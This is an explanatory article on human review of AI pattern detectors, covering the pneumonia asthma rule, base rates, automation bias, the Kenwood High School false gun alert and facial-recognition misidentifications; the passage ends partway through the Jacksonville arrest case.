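# Human Review of AI Pattern Detection When Context Is Missing

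## What a detected pattern does and does not tell a reviewer

In human review of AI pattern detection, a person called the reviewer checks what an automated system has found, before or after someone acts on it. A pattern detector scans data and flags items that resemble what it was built or trained to find, such as a shape like a gun in a camera image, a face similar to one in a photograph, or a patient whose records look like those of patients who died. What a flag means depends on context, the relevant facts that the detector did not use. Misinterpretation is acting on a flag as if it established more than the detector measured. Human oversight is the whole arrangement of people, information, time and authority for catching and correcting errors.

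A detector can work correctly and find a real pattern that would still be dangerous to act on, as happened in a hospital project in the 1990s.

### The asthma rule

The Cost-Effective Health Care project brought together researchers from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. They wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die of it, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and doctors could treat the others at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes their data on 14,199 adults who were inpatients at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. The data included 46 variables for each patient, among them age, other illnesses, blood tests and chest X-ray findings.

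One program in the project wrote its results as readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma run a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which returned to the same data two decades later, explains that the rule described the records correctly. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually admitted these patients directly to intensive care. The care worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than those without it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma probably watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner.

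Suppose a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to admit. A doctor might send a patient with asthma home because the model gave a low risk, and the patient would then miss the treatment that had made the risk low. The model estimated the chance of death given a patient's findings and the care that such patients usually received. To decide on admission, the doctor would need the chance of death given the same findings and treatment at home. The two may be close for most patients with mild pneumonia but could differ greatly for patients with asthma, and none of the 46 variables recorded what treatment anyone had received.

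The researchers knew they were making this leap, though not where it would fail. Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), who built the rule-learning system described in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, pointed out that any model trained on these records had really learned to predict death among inpatients. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would have supplied the missing comparison, but Cooper and colleagues judged such a trial unethical because it would have sent some severely ill people home.

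Ordinary testing could not have exposed the problem. The team set aside 4,352 patients to test its models, but those patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same kind of care. The asthma rule would therefore have improved a model's score on them.

The problem came to light because somebody could read the rule and find it strange. The researchers took it to the project's doctors, who supplied the explanation about intensive care. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, whose workings nobody could read, and the team assumed that they had picked up the same pattern. The team could have repaired that one fault, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but it rejected the networks because it could not tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have recommended sending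 them home. The team preferred logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a researcher could find the weight on asthma and change it.

Caruana and colleagues later showed that a readable model need not be a weaker one. They used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each variable and from a few pairs of variables:

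log odds of death = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the value of one variable, such as age, and the curve fⱼ gives the contribution of each possible value. Clinicians can look at every curve. The asthma curve dipped below zero, and an expert could flatten it or redraw it above zero without changing the others. This model scored 0.857 and logistic regression 0.843 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its curves also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to protect patients, which the 1990s team had not noticed. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing such models, repairs the asthma curve by giving asthma patients an average risk. It calls this a conservative edit because their risk should arguably be above average.

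Even when a model is readable, a reviewer may not be able to tell from it why a pattern occurs. The same curves show risk jumping at about age 67 and again at about 86, and Caruana and colleagues could only guess whether the cause was retirement and a change of insurance, a difference in how doctors treat the very old, or an accident of the fitting. The intensive-care explanation was also an inference, made by experienced doctors, and the database had no treatment variable to confirm it. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, distinguishes systems that a clinician can examine directly from opaque ones that produce a written rationale for their output. Examining a system directly can be part of checking its answer, whereas a written rationale from an opaque system is another output that needs checking.

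The asthma pattern was an error only in some settings. Caruana notes that an insurance company setting aside money for future care would want to keep the pattern because it makes mortality forecasts more accurate. Whether the model is right depends on the decision it will be used for, which a reviewer cannot tell from the score alone.

### Four ways context goes missing

The pneumonia records also show that "missing context" covers several different situations, which call for different responses from a reviewer.

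Some facts were never recorded, so a reviewer cannot find them by searching. The database did not record how quickly patients had sought help, and it left out patients whom doctors had treated at home. The reviewer has to make a new observation, by examining the patient or asking a question, or leave the matter open.

Other facts were correct when recorded but have since changed. The pneumonia records ended in December 1988, and the asthma rule held only while hospitals kept treating asthma the same way. An individual entry can also become outdated. For example, a file may show no history of asthma because the patient was diagnosed last month. Reviewers need to see the date of the information, which many displays leave out, and they need a way to update it.

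The missing fact is often recorded in another system or known to someone else. The project's doctors knew how hospitals handled asthma long before the program printed its rule. Meanwhile, a related study was collecting outcomes for pneumonia patients treated at home as well as in hospital, and Ambrosino and colleagues planned to test their model against those outcomes. In such cases, a telephone call can be enough if the reviewer knows whom to call and has the time.

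Data processing can also erase information that someone recorded. The company that compiled the database entered a zero both when a measurement was normal and when the medical record did not mention it. Heart rate was entered as zero for 91% of patients, and Caruana and colleagues found no patient with a recorded rate between 40 and 120 beats per minute, a range that includes nearly every healthy adult. A reviewer cannot tell from a zero whether the pulse was normal or missing from the record. The admission data also kept only the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours, so a model could use a fever that developed a day after the doctor had to decide. The reviewer would need the original chart to check either the pulse or the timing of the fever.

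A flag or a risk score of 3% looks the same whether the underlying data are complete, stale or full of ambiguous zeros, so the reviewer has to check where it came from before judging whether it is right.

### Base rates

Even with perfect records, a flag from an accurate detector can be very weak evidence when the base rate is low. The base rate is the share of scanned items that really are what the detector looks for.

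A hypothetical detector scans 100,000 items, 10 of which are real cases. It finds 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other items.

| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.9 | 500 | 510 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | 99,490 | 99,490 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The reviewer receives about 510 flags, and about 10 of them are correct. The positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is 9.9 ÷ 510, or about 2%. A vendor could truthfully advertise this detector as 99.5% accurate, because it classifies 99,500 of the 100,000 items correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

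The 2% figure depends on how common real items are, as well as on the detector. If 1,000 of the 100,000 items were real, the same detector would produce 990 correct flags and 495 wrong ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be correct. An organisation that buys a detector based on trials in which real items were common, then uses it where they are rare, should expect most of its flags to be false.

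The pneumonia project had the same difficulty in reverse, because nine in ten patients survived. When Ambrosino and colleagues set their program to weight falsely reassuring and falsely alarming predictions equally, it produced rules that were right for about 90% of the test patients, largely by labelling 99% of them low risk. Of the 4,305 patients with that label, 422 died. The researchers then gave falsely reassuring predictions thirty times the weight of falsely alarming ones. Accuracy fell to 45%, but only 15 of the 1,521 patients labelled low risk died, which met the clinicians' target of a predictive value of about 99%.

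A detector with a low predictive value can still be acceptable. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports interim results from a large Swedish trial in which radiologists read screening mammograms with AI support. They called back 2.2% of the women and found cancer in 6.1 of every 1,000 screened, so a little over a quarter of those called back had cancer. That is tolerable because a recall leads to further examination, but it would be indefensible if the flag led straight to surgery.

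### What a reviewer adds

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the value of a review in numbers. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it is not:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how often the evidence would turn up if the flag were correct with how often it would turn up if the flag were wrong. The detector flags 99% of real items and 0.5% of others, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 198, which is strong evidence by most standards. But the odds that an item was real were only 10 to 99,990 before the flag, and multiplying them by 198 raises them to about 0.02, or 1 to 50.

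Suppose the reviewer now gets independent evidence, such as a witness's account, a second measurement by another method, or a record from another agency. If this evidence is 20 times as likely when the flag is correct as when it is wrong, the odds rise from 0.0198 to 0.396, and the probability from about 2% to about 28%, still well short of an even chance. A second independent item of the same strength would raise it to about 89%. If the first item instead pointed to an innocent explanation and was 20 times as likely when the flag is wrong, the probability would fall from about 2% to about 0.1%.

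A reviewer who sees only the image or score that the detector processed, and who tends to trust the detector, might confirm 99% of the correct flags and 95% of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of a confirmation is then 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or 1.04, so the probability that the flag is correct stays at about 2%. The file now records a human approval, and anyone who treats that approval as a second opinion will badly overestimate the strength of the case.

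A reviewer's errors are hard to keep independent of the detector's, because whatever misled the detector is liable to mislead a person who looks at the same thing. Cooper and colleagues compared the mistakes of five pneumonia models, built by different methods from the same records. When each model was set to predict that about 60% of the patients would survive, at least one model wrongly predicted survival for 144 patients who died, and all five did so for 33 of them. If the models had erred independently and every death had been equally hard to foresee, the expected number of deaths missed by all five would have been less than one. Some deaths were hard to predict from those 46 variables, whatever the method. A person given the same 46 numbers would have had the help of clinical experience but would have lacked the same facts.

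### Automation bias

Reviewers also fail when the contrary evidence is in front of them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong output despite contrary evidence (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The concept comes from research on aircraft cockpits, where computers had taken over much of the navigation and fault detection by the 1990s. In *Automation bias*, a study of airline-style flying in simulators, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) traced it to a mental shortcut in which pilots relied on the machine's signals instead of actively searching for information and checking for themselves.

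*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early demonstration of the bias in a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of the pilots using it did so despite contrary evidence from their instruments. Among pilots using a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

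In *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested students on a simplified flight task. Some had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, while the others had only gauges and a map. Skitka told the aided group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, of which aided participants missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for unaided participants. The aid also gave six directives that the gauges contradicted, and participants followed an average of 3.92 of them. The aided group still did better over all 100 events, with about 89 correct responses against 84. An average improvement is therefore weak evidence of how well people catch a machine's errors, because the benefit when the aid is right can outweigh the harm when it is wrong.

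In a follow-up experiment, Skitka found no difference in either kind of error between single participants and two-person crews in which both members had the job of monitoring the instruments. In the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that a related habit, monitoring automation too little, affected both novices and experts and that simple practice did not eliminate it. A reviewer's own account of the check is also weak evidence, because the pilots whom Mosier and colleagues studied tended to "remember" confirming signals that had never appeared.

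Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if contrary evidence was within reach, which matters a good deal for diagnosing failed reviews. A pilot who follows a bad instruction shows the bias if the instruments contradict it, but not if nothing does. They would also exclude errors by people whose workload left no reasonable time to check. They divide the remaining cases into a weak form, in which the operator never consults the available evidence, and a strong form, in which the operator sees it and defers to the machine anyway.

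By that standard, many bad approvals of AI flags are not automation bias. A reviewer with one cropped image, no phone number and ten seconds has nothing to weigh against the flag. Training that reviewer to be more sceptical might lead them to reject more flags, but it would not help them choose the right ones to reject.

Missed cases need separate attention because most reviewers see only what the detector has flagged. In the worked example, only about one unflagged item in a million is real, so the absence of a flag is excellent evidence that the pattern is absent. Greengrass's warning that clinicians must not treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a disease is absent is therefore too strong if taken literally. But the figure depends on the 99% detection rate holding for the items at hand, and it covers only what the detector looks for. The absence of an alert may be very weak evidence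 for a patient unlike those in the test data, or for a disease outside the system's scope.

### Catch rate and wrongful override

Two rates measure a reviewer's performance. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer identifies as wrong, and the wrongful override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Skitka's aided participants resisted about 2 of the 6 wrong directives, a catch rate of roughly 35%, even though the same screen showed gauges that were always correct.

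Neither number means much alone. A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate, and one who approves everything never commits a wrongful override. Together they give the evidential weight of a flag that has survived review:

likelihood ratio of an upheld flag = (1 − wrongful override rate) ÷ (1 − catch rate)

A catch rate of 95% with no wrongful overrides gives the ratio of 20 used earlier. In the example of 510 flags, the reviewer removes 475 false ones and leaves about 35, of which 10 are real. If the reviewer also wrongly rejects 5% of the correct flags, the ratio falls only to 19, but on average one real item is lost in every two batches. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed item does. Measuring either rate requires outputs whose correct answers are already known, such as seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real outputs.

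Algorithm aversion can lead reviewers to override a system wrongly. Jovchevski and colleagues point to research in which people who have seen a system make mistakes discount its advice even where it outperforms them. Caruana and colleagues faced a similar risk of wrongful override when lung disease and chest pain appeared to protect patients in their model. They again suspected that early, aggressive care explained the pattern, but wanted to investigate further before removing either term.

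Low base rates make the temptation worse. After fifty false flags in a row, a reviewer has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. A reviewer who rejected all 510 flags in the example without looking at them would be right 98% of the time but would miss every real item the detector found.

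## The Baltimore County school gun alert

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police officers with guns drawn handcuffed and searched a group of teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. A gun detector that scans the school's camera footage had flagged one of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, who was holding a bag of Doritos. Human reviewers had recognised the mistake and cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, but the officers never received the cancellation.

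### From camera frame to police

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells Gun Detect, software that searches video from a customer's existing security cameras for objects resembling firearms. Baltimore County Public Schools introduced it in 2023 and had it running in every school by spring 2024. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) puts the number of cameras at over 7,000. The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet, cites a figure of 9,500 from Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, the state watchdog that later investigated the incident.

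The software checks frames for people and the objects around them and estimates how likely a weapon is to be present. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that a detection that meets a set threshold goes first to Omnilert's own monitoring staff. According to SoftwareOne's *Professional Monitoring*, a reseller's description of the service, staff can switch between the full frame, an enlargement of the suspected gun and a short video clip. If they pass the alert on, the district receives the footage, enlarged images and the alert's current status.

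Staff in the district's Department of School Safety then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, after which nobody is supposed to do anything more. They can also use context that a remote monitor lacks, such as a drama rehearsal that evening or where an armed school police officer is usually posted. Principals and other administrators receive the same alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes". Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five in the school system and ten in the county police department, but only three took part in the decision to cancel it.

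Omnilert has described the division of labour between software and people in two ways that are hard to reconcile. *Seamless Integration of Leading AI Gun Detection and Full-Scale Emergency Management* advertises a three-step process that recognises both a gun and "behavior consistent with gun violence". Elsewhere, Omnilert says a person verifies each detection because computers have blind spots in interpreting human behaviour and intent. The second description fits the Kenwood alert better, since Allen was sitting with teammates and eating a snack.

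### The evening of 20 October

Allen and his friends were waiting for a ride home after football practice. At 7:04 p.m. Omnilert issued the alert for review. By 7:06 the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a Maryland Safe Schools facilitator from the police department had reviewed and cancelled it.

The school's principal had received the alert as a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. At 7:17, eleven minutes after the cancellation, the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. School hours were over, so the resource officer called the local police precinct. The first officer reached the school at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

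Allen told the local television station WMAR that "like eight cop cars" arrived and that officers pointed guns at him, told him to get on his knees and handcuffed him. They found no gun. PC Gamer's *Multiple police cars showed up to a school after surveillance system monitored* reports that three minutes after apprehending the students, officers noticed the blue Doritos bag in a bin and worked out what had happened.

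Allen and three of the other teenagers sued in November 2026. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, announced the case in *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026). The teenagers allege that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking that the alert was still active, and that the officer forwarded the screenshot to the county police. No court has ruled on these allegations.

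The claim about Allen grew stronger as it passed from one person to the next. At 7:04, the claim was that a program had found something gun-like in an image. By 7:23, it was that a person had a weapon, although nobody had seen a gun in the meantime. News of the cancellation was lost along the way. A screenshot would make that almost inevitable, because it does not update when someone cancels the alert. A resource officer who examined one carefully still could not have learned that the alert had been canceled without calling the safety office or checking the live alert.

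### Three human judgements

Omnilert's monitor was the first person to judge the image, and passed it on. The students' lawyers call this a missed error. Omnilert maintains that the system operated as designed, because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. Passing the image on was a mistake if the monitor was supposed to confirm that there was a gun, but defensible if the job was to remove obvious false alarms and leave doubtful images to the district, which resolved this one within two minutes.

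Omnilert's marketing suggests that its monitors do the more demanding job of confirming a gun. The company calls the service *Real-Time Human Verification*, and the reseller's listing describes professionals who "verify gun threats". A principal who receives an alert from such a service could reasonably assume that a trained person has confirmed a gun, when the monitor may only have been unable to rule one out.

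The district's safety staff then quickly and correctly judged that there was no threat. The district has not explained what convinced them, but they had the alert for two minutes at most, so the footage probably showed enough to settle the question. The Kenwood case is therefore poor evidence that people cannot check a gun detector's output.

The principal acted eleven minutes later without having noticed the cancellation. This may be the weak form of automation bias, since the principal could have checked the text message announcing the cancellation. But the principal did not simply obey the alarm. In a statement to investigators quoted by the Banner, the principal described watching the video, trying to contact safety staff, and noticing the cancellation only after speaking with police who had already cleared the school grounds.

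It was reasonable for the principal to watch the video more closely, but this was a weak check because the same footage had misled the detector, and the monitor had failed to rule out a gun after seeing it. The decisive evidence was the conclusion three other people had reached, and enlarging the image made that easier to miss.

The police had their own chances to stop the response. eSecurity Planet's *AI Misfire* quotes the department's position that its officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time." That may be a fair defence of the officers at the school, who were answering a report of an armed person, but it is a weaker defence of the department, because one of its staff had helped to cancel the alert and ten of its people were on the recipient list.

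### The inspector general's findings

The inspector general's office opened its investigation after several complaints. Some alleged that the detector was ineffective, and others alleged that it targeted disadvantaged students and students of colour. The office sent its findings to the district in November 2025.

The investigation concluded that the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand triggered the alert, and that the software had not identified a blue bag of chips as a threat. His hand held an "unidentified item" that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers near hip or pocket level. According to Matthews, the investigators also mentioned the object's reflective properties. An Omnilert spokesperson said the company thought the lighting on the bag made it look like a gun. Allen disagreed when the police showed him the image.

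The detector raised an alarm about a boy with a snack, and whether the bag or his hand misled it does little to excuse the error. The distinction does affect how to check such an alert. If the grip and angle of the hand misled the software, enlarging the hand shows a reviewer the most misleading part of the scene. A wider shot or longer clip that shows the boy eating from the bag would be more informative.

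The investigators also found that a user who opened the image on a phone and zoomed in on the student's hand could miss the text message announcing the cancellation. They recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text notifications so that everyone would see alerts in the same format.

The district told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but it supplied no attendance logs, so the office could not verify the claim. The office also found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training, and that its procedures allowed staff to report a cancelled alert to the police as if it were active. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color when mistaking* also reports the finding that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police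 are involved. Safety staff could cancel an alert in Omnilert's system, but they had no comparable way to cancel a police response that had started with a telephone call.

The office advised the district to reconsider how many people receive alerts and to train school executives and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and reported that it had retrained all administrators in November and that the police had reminded resource officers of the after-hours procedure. Training may well help, since the principal was supposed to deal directly with the central safety office. But the principal did try to reach that office at some point, and a reminder to call won't help much if nobody answers. The students' lawyers propose that dispatchers would have to verify an alert's status before sending officers. That would have caught the Kenwood error whatever the principal did, provided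 the dispatcher knew the report had come from Omnilert.

The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software does not use a person's race or gender and analyzes only a moving object. This does not fully support the conclusion, because a program that never receives race as an input can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, for instance if it is worse at separating a dark object from a dark-skinned hand. Settling the matter would require comparing false alert rates among students of different races. AFRO reports that civil rights groups, including the Randallstown branch of the NAACP, saw systemic bias in the incident and called for audits of the AI, which could include such a comparison.

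Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, rejects the finding. He believes the system would not have flagged a white woman walking a dog past the school, and he doubts that the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white. Testing the software could not resolve his doubt about the principal's judgement.

### What the 96% and 1% figures mean

Omnilert's monitors dismissed about 96% of the software's initial detections. Of the alerts they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. That means monitors forwarded about 400 of every 10,000 detections, and fewer than 4 of those led to a call. The Banner reports that staff received thousands of alerts in all. If that means at least 2,000, the software made at least 50,000 initial detections in two years, or nearly 70 a day across the district.

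The investigation counted the alerts that needed a police response. The students' lawsuit cites it for the claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, but it does not show this, because a detector can correctly identify a gun that doesn't call for police. Omnilert's *Experts Share the Value of AI Security Technology* summarises a radio interview in which the inspector general, Richard Henry, discussed the alerts that monitors had dismissed. These included alerts triggered by police officers, school resource officers, cadets in ROTC (a military training programme for students), props for school plays and games of Senior Assassin, in which students typically stalk one another with water guns. An officer's pistol is a real gun, so the detector was correct to flag it. A replica at least resembles the gun shape that the software looks for, whereas flagging a bag of chips is plainly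 a mistake. Calculating a misidentification rate would require sorting all the alerts into these groups and counting them. Based on the two percentages alone, the rate could be low or very high.

For a person deciding whether to send armed police, though, the 1% figure is the more useful of the two. The positive predictive value of a forwarded alert, as a sign that police were needed, was below 1% even after a professional monitor had looked at it. Such a low figure is unsurprising because attackers with guns are so rare in schools. A chance of one in a few hundred that someone is about to open fire is still worth taking seriously, but it justifies an urgent call to the safety office much more clearly than it justifies pointing guns at teenagers.

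The 96% figure is roughly the share of unnecessary detections that the monitors stopped, since hardly any detections needed police. It does not measure how often they dismissed a detection that did need a response.

The students also allege that the software reported a 90% probability of a gun at Kenwood. A 90% score is a true probability only if about nine in ten alerts with that score involve a gun, and even then the gun might be in an officer's holster. But a principal who reads "90%" on a phone is likely to take it as the chance that a student is armed.

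Henry's own summary was more generous than these numbers. Omnilert quotes him as saying, "We found that this system works 100% of the time." Since his office had found that monitors threw out nearly all of the detections, this can only mean that the software raised alerts and people reviewed them as the design intended, not that the alerts were right.

### The lawsuit and the replies

The four students filed their case, *Allen, et al. v. Omnilert, et al.*, in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County on 17 November 2026. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its Board of Education and individual school and police officials. The students accuse Omnilert of negligence, the police of unlawful stops and searches, and school officials of failing to adopt adequate procedures. They seek damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or comparable systems until adequate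 procedures exist for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for*, quotes the complaint's charge that officials deployed the technology with "no standards or protocols" against false alerts. Taken literally, the charge is overstated, because the district had a protocol and its safety staff followed it correctly within two minutes. The Lawyers' Committee makes a better case for the students in *Omnilert*, a web page about the lawsuit, by blaming gaps in how officials communicated and acted on the cancellation. The inspector general's findings support that account.

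The district responded that the investigation confirmed the findings of an internal review, and that a "multi-tiered approach" to safety protects students. In October 2025 the district had also shown County Councilman Julian Jones examples in which, he said, Omnilert captured information that "helped prevent bad outcomes", but it gave no details of them in its public statement. Jones, a former fire chief who had called for a review of the procedures, told the Banner that "when something really, really bad happens, you have multiple failure points."

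### The missed gun at Antioch High School

Nine months before the Kenwood incident, the same product missed a real gun. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, brought a handgun into the cafeteria, killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, injured another student and then shot himself. The school's cameras were connected to Omnilert. GZERO Media's *An AI weapon detection system failed in Nashville* cites Omnilert's chief executive, David Fraser, as saying that the shooter's location and proximity to the cameras prevented detection.

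Omnilert's service relies on human judgement only after the software detects a possible gun. In Nashville the software flagged nothing, so monitors had no image to examine and safety officials had no decision to make. A lower alert threshold would have helped only if the cameras had captured the gun and the software had scored it too low. If Fraser is right about the cameras, a lower threshold would have produced more false alarms and might still have missed the shooter.

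In May 2026, a student who survived the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. The student alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon. The court has not determined whether this is true. Techdirt's *Student Gets Handcuffed, Searched At Gunpoint Because AI Thought A Bag Of* (2025) treats Antioch and Kenwood together as evidence of a poor record. The two cases show that the system can miss a gun and can raise a false alarm, but one example of each is not enough to estimate how often either happens. The district could use its thousands of alerts to estimate how often the system raises false alarms. Armed attacks are too rare for any district to learn the miss rate from experience, so it would have to stage tests with replica guns at different distances,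 angles and light levels.

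## Arrests based on facial recognition matches

Safety staff at Kenwood High School took at most two minutes to see from the alert that there was no threat. A wrong facial recognition match is harder to spot by eye, because the software selects people who resemble the suspect. A detective who compares the two photographs may be right that they look alike and still arrest the wrong person. Wrongly matched people are usually cleared by evidence from outside the photographs, such as bank records and work time sheets.

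### How a search produces lookalikes

Police mostly use facial recognition for one-to-many searches, in which software compares a photograph of an unknown person, called the probe image, with a whole database of known people. The software finds the face in the image and converts it into a template, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers. Its developers have trained it so that two photographs of the same person usually give vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. It then scores the probe's vector x against each stored vector yᵢ, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

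sᵢ = (x · yᵢ) ÷ (‖x‖ ‖yᵢ‖)

Finally it ranks the database by score and returns the most similar faces as a candidate list.

An agency can let the software return a list of fixed length, say the best 50 faces, however poor the best may be. Such a search always puts somebody at the top, even if the culprit has never been in the database. Alternatively, the agency can set a threshold and see only the faces that score above it, in which case the search may return nobody. The number of wrong faces to expect is then roughly:

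false candidates = people in the database × false-match rate

The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. At a rate of one in a million, a search of a database of 10 million people returns about 10 wrong faces. If the culprit is also in the database and the software finds him, the list contains him and about 10 other people. If he is not in the database, everyone on the list is wrong, and the list may give no sign of this. Doubling the size of the database doubles the expected number of wrong faces.

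On good photographs, the best software can have a false match rate far below one in a million. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the standard public tests, enrolls 1.6 million people in its main test on police mugshots. It compares programs at a threshold where only 3 in every 1,000 searches for someone who isn't enrolled return a match. That is about two false matches per billion comparisons, and at that threshold the best programs still find well over 99% of the people who are enrolled.

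Those results come from posed portraits. In NIST's tests, programs miss matches much more often when the photo being searched comes from a self-service kiosk, where people often look down or stand partly out of the frame. A still from a shop's ceiling camera can be worse. An officer who wants a lead from a bad still may have to lower the threshold or drop it, so the results include lookalikes again. NIST also reported in 2019 that, in one-to-one comparisons, many programs falsely matched two Asian or two African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as two white faces.

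### Angela Lipps

A woman with a fake identity card repeatedly stole from banks around Fargo, North Dakota, and surveillance cameras recorded her. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports, based on a later lawsuit, that an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the card's photograph through facial recognition software, which returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, as a potential lead.

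At best, this search could have shown whose face was on the card. A forger can use anyone's photograph, so even a correct match would not have identified the woman at the bank counter. Someone still had to compare Lipps with the surveillance footage. Lipps alleges that the comparison would have ruled her out, because her build, facial features and tattoos were different.

Lucas Heck, the Fargo detective who requested the arrest warrant, had not run the facial recognition search himself. Lipps alleges that he did not investigate properly or establish probable cause, the reasonable grounds that American police need for an arrest. Officers arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025. Her bank records, which existed before Heck requested the warrant, eventually showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal,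 2026) reports that she also said she had never been to North Dakota. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve.

Reports differ on how long she spent in jail. Ratanpal and ABC News give six months, while *Fargo Facial Recognition* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, gives 108 days. She was arrested in July and released on 24 December, between 146 and 176 days later, so six months is rounded up and 108 days is too short. The lower figure probably covers only her detention in Tennessee, which ended when officers took her to North Dakota in October. Part of that time was spent resolving alleged probation violations from an unrelated case, so the match led to her arrest but may not account for every day in custody. In North Dakota, the court set a bond of $100,000, which she could not pay.

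Fargo's police department at first denied any wrongdoing. In March 2026, then-chief Dave Zibolski acknowledged "investigative errors" and said officers should not have used the facial recognition tool, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). Zibolski apologised to the community but not to Lipps, citing an active investigation. She sued the city and Heck in September for $10 million, saying she had lost her home and car while in jail. The city denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would bar her from bringing the claims again.

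### The Jacksonville arrests

On the night of 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. Police later arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. The fullest account of the investigation is the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union filed for Dillon. It presents Dillon's side, but it quotes police notes and the warrant application.

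An officer had used a mobile phone to photograph the restaurant's surveillance footage on a computer screen. The investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, circulated images of the suspect to other agencies, and Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a search. Dillon's lawyers believe that the police used the phone photographs for this search, in which case the probe image had lost detail twice. O'Connell recorded the result in his notes as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

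The 93% score measures how similar two face templates are, on a scale that differs from one program to another. It is not the probability that Dillon was the man in the footage, because it doesn't reflect how many faces the software searched or whether the culprit was among them. The sheriff's office has access to FACES, a Florida database that held over 38.5 million images in 2022. At a false-match rate of one in a million, a search of that size would return nearly 40 wrong images. A score of 93% would also mean little if the next five candidates had scored 92%, but Walters allegedly sent O'Connell no other candidates or scores.

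O'Connell did look for more evidence. He telephoned Dillon, who said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who had been on duty that night, and the manager was "100% percent sure" that the man was Dillon. O'Connell also requested a search of licence plate readers, which had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days on either side.

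The plate search that found no trace of Dillon's car was fairly weak evidence, since he could have travelled in another car or on roads without readers. The manager's description of the suspect as a regular customer was much stronger evidence, because Dillon lived 300 miles away and was very unlikely to be one. A sharper image might have shown whether the suspect had the scar.

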